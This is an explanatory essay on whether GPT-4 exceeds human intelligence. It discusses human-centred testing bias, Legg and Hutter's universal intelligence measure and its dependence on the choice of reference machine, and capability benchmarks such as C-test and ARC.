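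He used the cube nine times the next day, to get food and to explore other things. When the researchers hid it in a passageway, he found it and brought it back, and when they replaced it with a tractor tyre, he stood on the tyre in three sessions out of four. Foerder and colleagues think that earlier experimenters went wrong by treating the trunk as a hand. An elephant also smells and feels with the tip of its trunk, and it has to curl the tip back to hold a stick, which makes it harder to sense the food it is reaching for.

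Birds have an equally good case. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, describe an experiment in which jays hid worms and peanuts in separate trays. The jays preferred worms, but some had learned that worms rot. These birds searched for the worms four hours after hiding them, but after 124 hours they searched for the peanuts. The experimenters had removed all the food beforehand, so the birds couldn't smell it and apparently remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, although people had dismissed bird brains partly because they are small and look different from ours.

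These cases show that a test designed around human bodies and habits can hide a real ability, but not that whatever fails a human test must be clever. Researchers changed their minds about elephants because Kandula got the fruit, and about jays because the birds went to the right tray. Pointing out that the old tests were unfair would not have been enough. No one concluded that elephants were more intelligent than people. In *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, Smits even complained that de Waal had replaced one dogma with another.

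The parallel with the elephant is also weaker for GPT-4 than it looks. A written exam is more like the cube than the stick, which was a bad tool for an elephant, because it is close to the ideal test for a system that learned from text. It requires no hands or eyes, the question contains most of the relevant information, and the answer is short. GPT-4's nearest equivalent to the stick was the clumsy browsing tools it had to use for the web research questions in GAIA, where it did much worse than people.

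### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf make a more careful version of Ward A's complaint. They define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success at a task, and *competence* as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a competent student who panics performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people who study language models often worry that a model is performing well without competence, but rarely that a competent model is performing badly. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that failure always means a lack of competence, because an auxiliary factor unrelated to the ability being tested may have caused the failure.

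One of their examples is a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank. You can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or you can check which sentence it gives a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because a model can follow a grammar rule in its predictions without being able to answer questions about it. This fits Ward A's view of language models well, since the predictor has the ability but an exam question fails to bring it out.

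Unequal conditions can also distort a comparison with people. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more complicated than any the people had seen.

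A model may also need more time. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal step any number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it settled on the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only the first few repetitions would have concluded that it couldn't understand the sentence.

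Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, adds that people tend to compare machines with an exaggerated idea of human thinking, which he calls "anthropofabulation". His warning comes from research on apes, in which experimenters have tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. His own examples are mostly about image recognition. In one, networks confidently name objects in patterns that look meaningless to people, but the networks had to choose a label from a list and couldn't answer, as a person could, that the picture shows nothing. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the participants could usually guess which label the network had picked.

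Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point, but not as a list of conditions that any thinking system has to meet. One might object that it is the only sensible yardstick, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. But a model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person does it that way. A model that had only stored a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, similarly encourage researchers to look beyond benchmarks meant for humans.

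This is a good reason to distrust a list of GPT-4's failures. Better instructions alone, for example, greatly improved its rank on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. But these authors argue about one ability at a time, and in their best examples somebody removed a specific obstacle and the model then succeeded. Ward A wants GPT-4 to be credited with abilities in general before anyone has demonstrated them. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, the computer scientist Natalie Shapira argues the opposite, that current tests make the models seem more capable than they are.

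### Genius that nobody could recognise

The reader who objected that such a brilliant model would have produced recognisable works of genius agreed that language models are superhuman in speed and breadth of knowledge. The reader was most impressed by a conversation about methods for making AI safe, in which Microsoft's chatbot Bing produced the idea that each method worked at a different level of the mind's organisation, so they could all be used at once. The reader considered this insight ingenious but isolated, and expected real genius to produce many of them and build them into something larger.

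Ward A replies that people couldn't recognise genius in domains they don't understand or care about, but not caring about a domain is different from not understanding it. People who merely don't care can still set a test, as the Redwood researchers did when they had people guess the next word of random web pages. Even when people don't understand a domain, they can often check the answers. De Waal's example is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto. The numbers one to nine flash up in random places on a screen for a fifth of a second, and Ayumu then taps the places in the right order most of the time. De Waal managed five numbers, with a longer look, and thought nine impossible for a person. He could only speculate about how such a memory helps a chimpanzee, but people can see that Ayumu gets it right without knowing the memory's use or sharing the ability.

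Something very like Ward A's hidden genius has turned up in image recognition. Altering a photograph so slightly that people see no difference can stop a network from recognising what is in it. Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Buckner describes, trained networks only on such altered pictures and found that they then labelled ordinary new photographs well. The networks had apparently been using real patterns in the images that people can't see. So a machine may well have a skill that looks like a mistake to us, and researchers can discover it by checking the machine's answers against the world.

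Similar checks could have tested Ward A's reply on GPT-4. A tester could give the model a few hundred hourly water levels from a harbour, written as digits and recorded after its training data ended (mostly September 2021). The model would assign probabilities to the next reading, and the tester would score the probability it gave the actual reading, in bits. People would get the same readings, as would a proper forecasting program and a very simple one that just repeats the last tide. The programs are needed because people are so bad at this task that beating them proves little. If GPT-4 beat the people but lost to the simple program, it would be superhuman at predicting tides only in the sense that a tide table is. Beating the good program as well, on many unrelated kinds of data, would be strong evidence for Ward A. DeepMind's Chinchilla compressed images and sound better than some standard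 formats, which is a promising start, but that test didn't compare it with people.

A second test would distinguish Ward A's inference from the view that models are strong only where text is plentiful. It would compare GPT-4 with people at predicting two kinds of text that hardly anyone cares about. One kind is plentiful, such as server logs, cookie notices and lists of spare parts. The other is rare, such as notes in a private shorthand. GPT-4 would very probably beat people on the server logs. If it also beat them on the shorthand, after both had studied the same few pages, its ability would extend well beyond what it had read about. If it won only on the logs, Ward A would still be right that human tests miss a lot of skill, but much of that skill would be familiarity with routine text, which few people would call genius.

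A defender could answer any bad result by saying that GPT-4 is superhuman in some other domain. That answer gets weaker with each failure, because Ward A also claims that GPT-4 is *general*. Suppose that researchers draw ten domains at random from among those where they can check the answers. If GPT-4 were superhuman in half of them, the chance of its failing in all ten would be 1 in 1,024. If it were superhuman in only one in a hundred, the chance would be about 90%. Ten failures would therefore practically rule out the first possibility. They would be very weak evidence against the second, but a model that outdoes people in only one domain in a hundred is specialized rather than general.

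Later models suggest the reader's objection was sound. When AI became brilliant at mathematics, people heard about it at once. Very few people can follow the disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but a computer can check the main proof. People used GPT-4 heavily for years, and no comparable feat by it became well known.

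## Measures of intelligence that do not mention humans

Ward A's claim requires a measure of intelligence defined without reference to humans, and researchers have proposed several since the 1990s. The best known is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intended to apply equally to people, dogs, flies and computer programs. They condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that into a formula.

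### The formula for universal intelligence

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after a while and guess something else. Legg and Hutter use rewards because many agents can't understand instructions, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

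An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. The total reward in each can be at most 1.
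- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, averaged over chance events.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Researchers call it Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit in the environment's program halves it. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic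 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter estimate how some agents would score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation would beat it. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

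They don't know how people would score, but they suggest that people may not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. This might encourage Ward A, but GPT-4 is also a specialist, since it learned mostly from human text.

### A toy case with two agents

Suppose there are only three environments. In one, the same button always gives a reward. In another, the player has to alternate between two buttons. In the third, the player predicts the next word of web pages. A "learner" quickly spots simple patterns but has seen almost no text, and a "reader" has read the whole web but is poor at working out which button gives a reward. All the numbers are invented.

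| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Learner's reward | Reader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternate between buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Predict web text | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.328. The reader scores 0.5/4 + 0.4/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.203. The learner's score is well above the reader's, even though the reader earns nine times as much reward on text.

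A realistic calculation would give text far less weight than 1/32. An environment that needs a program of 1,000 bits (125 typed characters) has a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A program that produced anything like the web, a bar exam or a freelance project would have to be much longer, at least on an ordinary computer. So the tasks usually used to compare people with GPT-4 would hardly affect either score directly. The abilities they test would matter only if they also helped in very simple games.

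### Nobody can calculate K

Finding a short program for an environment shows only that K is no larger than the length of that program. Finding K exactly would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and no general method can identify which ones. Universal intelligence therefore cannot be computed exactly.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people check for many common ones. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them.

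This seems a fair reply, and there are ways to approximate K. One, Levin complexity, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps counts as 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Because running time adds to the total, a search for the smallest total can eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test from the definition. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, much like the toy case. That makes the score easy to calculate, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights.

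### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, or on the programming language. If a language has a built-in command that sets up a chess game, a chess program in that language can be very short. Defining K therefore requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Legg and Hutter thought that the choice of machine hardly mattered. Any such machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to K, and they expected the constant to be small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in their formula, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

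In the toy case, three bits are enough to reverse the result. Suppose another reference machine comes with a large store of web text, so that the text environment needs only 2 bits, while the game with one rewarded button needs 5. Both agents behave as before, but the learner now scores 0.9/32 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/4, about 0.153, and the reader scores 0.5/32 + 0.4/8 + 0.9/4, about 0.291, so the reader is now more intelligent by this measure.

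Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that much worse reversals are possible. Hutter had helped to invent the measure, but they conclude that it is "entirely subjective". In one of their constructions, an agent's first action brings it either the maximum reward forever or no reward at all. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so that first action determines whether the agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The designer can work out what AIXI would do and reward the other action, so even this supposedly perfect agent can score near the bottom. With other weights, an agent that does nothing at all can score near the top.

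Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Changing an ideal predictor's reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, because the predictor can recover from a wrong guess. An agent that acts may not be able to recover from a bad action. It may also never discover that another action would have earned more reward, because it never tries that action.

Leike and Hutter agree that such perverse machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can imitate each other, and proved that his method had no solution. One could also require that a machine be easy to translate into some ordinary computer, but somebody would still have to choose that computer.

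The reply still has some force in easy cases. Under almost any sensible choice of machine, a person will rank above an agent that presses buttons at random. But GPT-4 and people, like the reader and the learner, are good at very different things, so which of them ranks higher might well depend on which sensible machine is chosen.

### If every problem counted equally

Perhaps one could avoid choosing weights by weighting every problem equally. In the toy case, the learner and the reader would then tie, with an average of 0.6 each. That tie is a coincidence of the invented numbers, but they would have to tie if the average included *every* possible problem.

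Suppose that a player sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. After 0, 0, a player who trusts patterns will guess 0, which is right for the sequence 000 and wrong for 001. Guessing 1 would also be right for one of the two sequences. The same is true after any other beginning, so averaged over all eight sequences, every player is right half the time, including one who tosses a coin. Mathematicians have proved similar results for much broader kinds of searching and learning, and call them no-free-lunch theorems.

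The researcher Bruce Edmonds argued that these theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. This is correct, but it means that one agent can be more intelligent than another only because some problems count for more. Intelligence would be no use in a world where patterns were as likely to break as to continue.

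We could still rank two agents without any weights if one did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this never happens when all computable environments are included. Suppose two agents act identically for 49 moves and differently on the 50th. After that move, one environment always rewards the first agent and never the second, and another does the opposite. So neither GPT-4 nor a person can be better than the other in every environment.

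### What "objective" can mean

Universal intelligence is objective in the sense that its definition does not mention humans. Once somebody has chosen the reference machine, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the choice of machine determines how much each environment counts toward the score, and the definition doesn't specify which machine to use.

A cost-of-living index has the same limitation. Two economists who use the same basket of goods will agree on which of two cities is cheaper, but the ranking may reverse if the basket is mostly food instead of mostly rent. Calling one city "objectively cheaper" makes sense if it is cheaper on every basket a normal household might buy. Similarly, Ward A could reasonably call GPT-4 objectively more intelligent than people if GPT-4 scored higher on a wide range of plausible reference machines. Nobody has shown this, and the toy case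 suggests it would be hard to show for agents with such different strengths.

Researchers who like the measure tend to use it as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes inspiration from it to describe intelligence as a continuous scale that runs from AGI through artificial superintelligence to AIXI. But its working definition of superintelligence still refers to humans, since it requires an AI to have superhuman abilities at virtually all tasks "of human interest".

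### Halving a search space

It is possible to make Ward A's own fuzzy idea, "efficiently halving" the weighted size of a search space, more precise.

Suppose one of 1,024 keys opens a door. A searcher who repeatedly splits the remaining keys into two equal piles and asks whether the right key is in the first pile will find it after ten questions, because 1,024 halved ten times is 1. A searcher who tries the keys one by one will need about 512 attempts on average. Both find the right key, but the first is far more efficient.

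The possibilities need weights because some are more likely than others. If the right key has a 50% chance of being among the 16 on a hook by the door, asking about those 16 halves the weighted search space, even though a "no" leaves 1,008 keys. If the search is for the next token and the weights are a model's probabilities, the number of halvings is the token's surprisal in bits, so Ward A's idea reduces to prediction loss.

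Yudkowsky had proposed a related measure 15 years earlier, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He measures how small a target a mind hits. One takes all possible outcomes, counts those that the mind would consider at least as good as the one it achieved, and calculates

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good)

For a searcher who finds the only key that opens the door, this is log₂(1,024/1), or 10 bits. But the figure depends on what the searcher wants. Suppose that the key is one of 256 brass keys and also happens to be the newest of all:

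| What the searcher wants | Keys at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| To open the door | 1 | 10 bits |
| Any brass key | 256 | 2 bits |
| The oldest key possible | 1,024 | 0 bits |

The searcher holds the same key in every row, so Yudkowsky's measure requires a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. It also requires weights for the outcomes, just as universal intelligence requires weights for environments. For example, if the right key lies on top of the pile and a random grab would pick it half the time, finding it takes only 1 bit.

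Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores effort. The person who asked ten questions and the person who tried hundreds of keys both score 10 bits. Ward A's word "efficiently" would deal with this, but one would then have to decide whether to count questions, seconds, energy or computer operations. Another reader pointed out that wealth also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky said in reply to comments that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an account of efficiency and a way to compare domains. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several rival formulas, and its general framework also needs preferences over outcomes and an assumption about what would happen by default.

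The measure is especially hard to apply to GPT-4 because it isn't clear what GPT-4 prefers. Yudkowsky suggests inferring a mind's preferences from some of its behaviour and then checking whether they help to predict the rest. By this test, there is no point in saying that a coin that always lands heads *wants* to land heads. One could assume that a pretrained model "wants" to give the true token a high probability, but then the measure again only shows how well the model predicts. If one assumes instead that it wants to do what its users ask, people are choosing the goals.

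### People and a simple program take the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave 20 people and a program the same test, based on a simplified version of universal intelligence. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The program was Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

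The test was a game on coloured squares. Two symbols moved around the squares in a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other leaving penalties, and the player had to work out which symbol left rewards and follow it. The researchers avoided pictures such as a skull and crossbones, which would have given people a hint. Each test had seven rounds, with between three and nine squares and 350 moves in all. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random would average 0.

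People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, with no statistically significant difference. Both tended to score lower when the pattern was more complex, as the theory predicts, though the link was weaker for people.

The conditions favoured the program in some ways. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar games and chosen a good one. They could also reset it before each round, whereas memories of the previous round may have confused people. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the main problem was the test itself. They concluded that it was not general enough, because nobody would consider Q-learning as intelligent as a university lecturer. They blamed the weights, which favour simple environments and so fill the test with trivial patterns, leaving out social interaction and the gradual build-up of knowledge, which could reveal intelligence better.

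This conclusion was sensible, but it is a problem for Ward A. The researchers had a test that didn't mention humans, and they rejected its result because it conflicted with their ordinary judgement of who was smarter. People judge other instruments the same way, and would throw away a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water. But if ordinary judgement decides which objective measures are any good, a measure can correct that judgement only in unclear cases. Ward A could instead accept the result and say that people are no more intelligent than Q-learning, but then being "past human intelligence" would be a very modest achievement.

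### Tests of language models

In a simpler kind of test, the test-taker has to find the next item in a sequence. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the first version, the C-test, in 1998. It resembles an IQ test, but a formula based on Levin complexity determines how hard each question is. One question is to continue a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because every second letter follows the series a, c, e, g, while the others run backwards through the alphabet from a. This sequence has a complexity of 12, compared with 9 for a, d, g, j. Legg and Hutter report that the results for people were intuitively reasonable, but they criticise the test for not letting the test-taker interact with anything.

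SuperARC, by Hector Zenil and colleagues, applies similar ideas to language models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes SuperARC's main finding as rather unflattering. When asked for the pattern behind a sequence, the models mostly gave the equivalent of an instruction to print the sequence, which is correct but explains nothing. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed list of sequences, mostly of zeros and ones, allows sequences with more than one reasonable continuation, and treats cultural knowledge as contamination. These objections are reasonable, although Hernández-Orallo designed a rival test.

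Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found much the same thing in *The KoLMogorov Test*. They gave models short sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that would output each one. Some sequences came from real sound recordings, Wikipedia text or human DNA, and others from random combinations of simple operations. One sequence included the run 110, 113, 116 and so on, which a program can produce with a single instruction to count up in threes. The test is hard to cheat on because anyone can run the program to check its output and measure its length.

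GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, wrote a correct program for 45% of the artificial sequences and between 36% and 84% of the natural ones, depending on the type. But its correct programs were on average longer than the files that gzip, a standard compression program, produced from the same sequences. In a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, more than 95% of those for natural sequences just repeated the input in some form, compared with 20% of those for artificial sequences, which had clear patterns to find.

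GPT-4o did badly at a different task from the one in which the language model Chinchilla compressed images and sound better than standard formats. Chinchilla only had to assign good probabilities, whereas Yoran and colleagues required an explicit rule that works without the model. The length of GPT-4o's programs is partly an artefact, because the researchers measured it with gzip, which isn't designed for short pieces of code. Gzip doesn't explain the wrong programs, though, many of which contained simple mistakes such as repeating a number too many times.

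A test with an objective scoring rule can still reward narrow preparation. Yoran and colleagues trained a much smaller model on a million artificial examples. It got 92.5% of new artificial sequences right, with programs only about half as long as gzip's files, but it got almost no natural sequences right.

The newest of these tests is Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE, from October 2026, which uses a small language model as its reference machine. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. The test measures hints by their surprisal in bits, which is higher when the small model gives the hint a lower probability. A sequence's difficulty is the lowest surprisal of any hint that lets the small model continue it correctly, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model then uses. If the hint "chemical elements" had a surprisal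 of 12 bits and the model then used 1,024 tokens, the difficulty would be 12 + 10 = 22 bits.

The test also excludes ambiguous questions. The sequence a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Neither rule is much simpler than the other, so the test excludes it. Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed all the checks with the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B.

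Twelve language models took the test, and they did worse as the difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The strongest was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated success rate fell to one third at 190 bits. The hardest question was at 380 bits, so the test still has room for better models. The models' scores agreed fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index (a correlation of 0.76 for the ten models on both). Like prediction loss, the test doesn't use human results but ranked models much as ordinary benchmarks do.

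Changing the reference machine changed some of the rankings. With Qwen3-14B, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: Haiku's success rate fell to one third at 105 bits, and Flash-Lite's at 94. With Phi-4, another small model, Haiku's fell to one third at 97 bits and Flash-Lite's at 125. The set of approved questions also differed from machine to machine, and the sets were small, so chance may explain part of the reversal. GPT-5.6 Sol came first and the two weakest models came last with every machine. The choice of reference machine may therefore change the order of models separated by small differences, but not of those separated by large ones, at least when the machines and the test-takers are all language models.

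C-test ONE also depends partly on humans, because its reference machines learned from human text. Sequences about chemistry or the kings of England are therefore easier than equally regular sequences about things that people never write about. Hernández-Orallo considers this mostly an advantage, because it makes the measure meaningful to people, but admits that it favours English and Western culture.

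### Where GPT-4 stands

No measure of this kind has placed GPT-4 above or below people, because nobody seems to have given GPT-4 and people the same test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people long before GPT-4 existed, and Yoran and colleagues compared GPT-4o with gzip. Nearly all the models tested on C-test ONE were much newer than GPT-4, and no people took that test, so it doesn't show whether the leading models of 2026 are above human level either.

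Researchers could easily give GPT-4 the 2011 game by describing the squares in words. But even a clear win would be weak evidence for Ward A, because Q-learning also kept up with people. A better experiment would give programmers and GPT-4 the artificial sequences from the KoLMogorov Test, with plenty of time and no tools. Good programmers would probably beat GPT-4, since each sequence came from a few simple operations and GPT-4o still failed on more than half of them.

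## Intelligence as efficiency of learning

A sequence made from a few simple operations tests whether someone can find a new rule from very little evidence. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this kind of learning is the core of intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. GPT-4 looks worse by this definition than by any other, because it needed far more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

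### How to buy skill

Chollet separates intelligence from skill because a system can become skilled without being good at learning. Its designers can give it an enormous amount of practice or build in the necessary knowledge, which he describes as ways to "buy" skill. Similarly, a tourist with a big enough phrasebook could order dinner in Finnish without having learned any Finnish, so we couldn't judge the tourist's gift for languages from the order.

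His formula is long, but without some of its weights it comes to this:

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is the share of the solution that the training did not cover. If the training covered every situation in the test, this difficulty is zero, and so is the system's score for that task, however well it performs. Experience includes only information that is relevant and new to the system, so rereading a page adds nothing.

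Suppose that two players both reach a skill level of 1 at a new card game, and that half of what they need to know never came up in practice. The first player knew 20% of what the game requires beforehand and learned another 30% from practice, which gives 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second knew 50% beforehand and learned the other 50% from practice, which gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The first player is twice as intelligent by this measure, even though they play equally well.

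Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet defines them using the shortest programs that solve a task. Universal intelligence has the same problem. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair test has to control.

### Why Chollet wants a human range of tasks

The formula averages over a range of tasks, so somebody has to choose the range. Chollet argues that it should consist of the kinds of task that people can do and care about, and calls a human frame of reference "necessary". Ward A recommends the opposite.

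Chollet starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no system outperforms any other if every possible problem counts equally. Human intelligence is broad but still specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of dots and bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems look almost the same. A measure of intelligence therefore has to cover a narrower range of problems, and Chollet thinks the human range is the only one we can currently assess in a meaningful way.

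The first half of this argument is strong, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call GPT-4 more intelligent than people without saying at what. The second half seems overstated. Researchers can score predictions of web text or tide levels, even though few people care about either, so they could include such tasks in the range. But they could not claim that including them was the neutral choice. Chollet also allows that other definitions of intelligence may be valid for other purposes, which leaves room for Ward A to propose and defend a different range.

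### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids are at most 30 by 30 cells with ten possible colours, each puzzle usually has two to six examples, and the rule changes with every puzzle.

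Here is a small puzzle of this type, made up for illustration, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
             Input      Output

Example 1    . R .      . . .
             . . .      . . .
             B . .      B R .

Example 2    G . .      . . .
             . . Y      . . .
             . . .      G . Y

Test         . . P        ?
             . O .
             . . W
```

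Most people will see that the coloured cells fall to the bottom. In the test grid, O falls to the bottom row, but W is already there below P, so P lands on top of it in the middle row. Neither example shows one cell landing on another. A solver who had learned only "copy every coloured cell to the bottom row" would get both examples right but not know where to put P, while somebody who thinks of the cells as falling objects would know.

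Chollet tried to limit the knowledge a solver needs to what people have from birth or acquire very early, such as basic counting and geometry and the idea that objects persist and can touch. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world. This is meant to stop anyone from getting a high score by knowing more.

People do well but not perfectly on ARC. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but they were probably not typical. In a separate study, 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set.

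GPT-4 did far worse than people on ConceptARC, a version of ARC with simpler puzzles about basic ideas, made by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her group. *Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a puzzle in which a yellow square on a blue one changes places with it, then a red circle and a green circle do the same. The solver has to swap a new pair of shapes. When Mitchell's group gave GPT-4 the ConceptARC puzzles as text in 2023, it solved about a third of them, compared with 91% for people.

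The format probably lowered GPT-4's score. A person sees at once that one cell is above another, but when the grid is written out row by row as text, those two cells are many tokens apart. However, a version of GPT-4 that could view images did even worse in the group's test. Chollet told Communications of the ACM that language models are "100% about memorization" and cannot adapt at all. GPT-4 got a third of the puzzles right, which is too many for that to be true, since the puzzles were new. But it is a very poor result for a model that did better than most applicants on several admission tests.

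### The puzzles fall

The original ARC puzzles no longer look like a lasting weakness of language models. GPT-4o solved only about 5% of them in 2024, but in December of that year an early version of the reasoning model o3 solved more than 75%. Chollet and his colleagues have been replacing their tests ever since, and a foundation called ARC Prize now runs them.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
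|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | GPT-4o: about 5% (2024) | Claude Opus 5: 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | Best competition entry: 24% (2025) | Best competition entry: 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play a new game without instructions | All models tested: under 1% (March) | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning kept between moves |

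The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the results from the end of 2026 come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

The grid puzzles have also become cheap to solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry, which scored 24%, cost $0.20 per puzzle. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could score more than 90% on both sets of grid puzzles at a negligible cost per puzzle. The winner of the 2026 competition used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

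ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition because it tests how efficiently a player learns. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. A model's score on each level is

(moves the person needed / moves the model needed)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes twice as many moves as that person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves count. Because the standard is the second-best of ten players, a typical person would also score below 100%.

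In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, at a total cost of about $26,000. With a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Six months earlier, no leading model had reached 1%.

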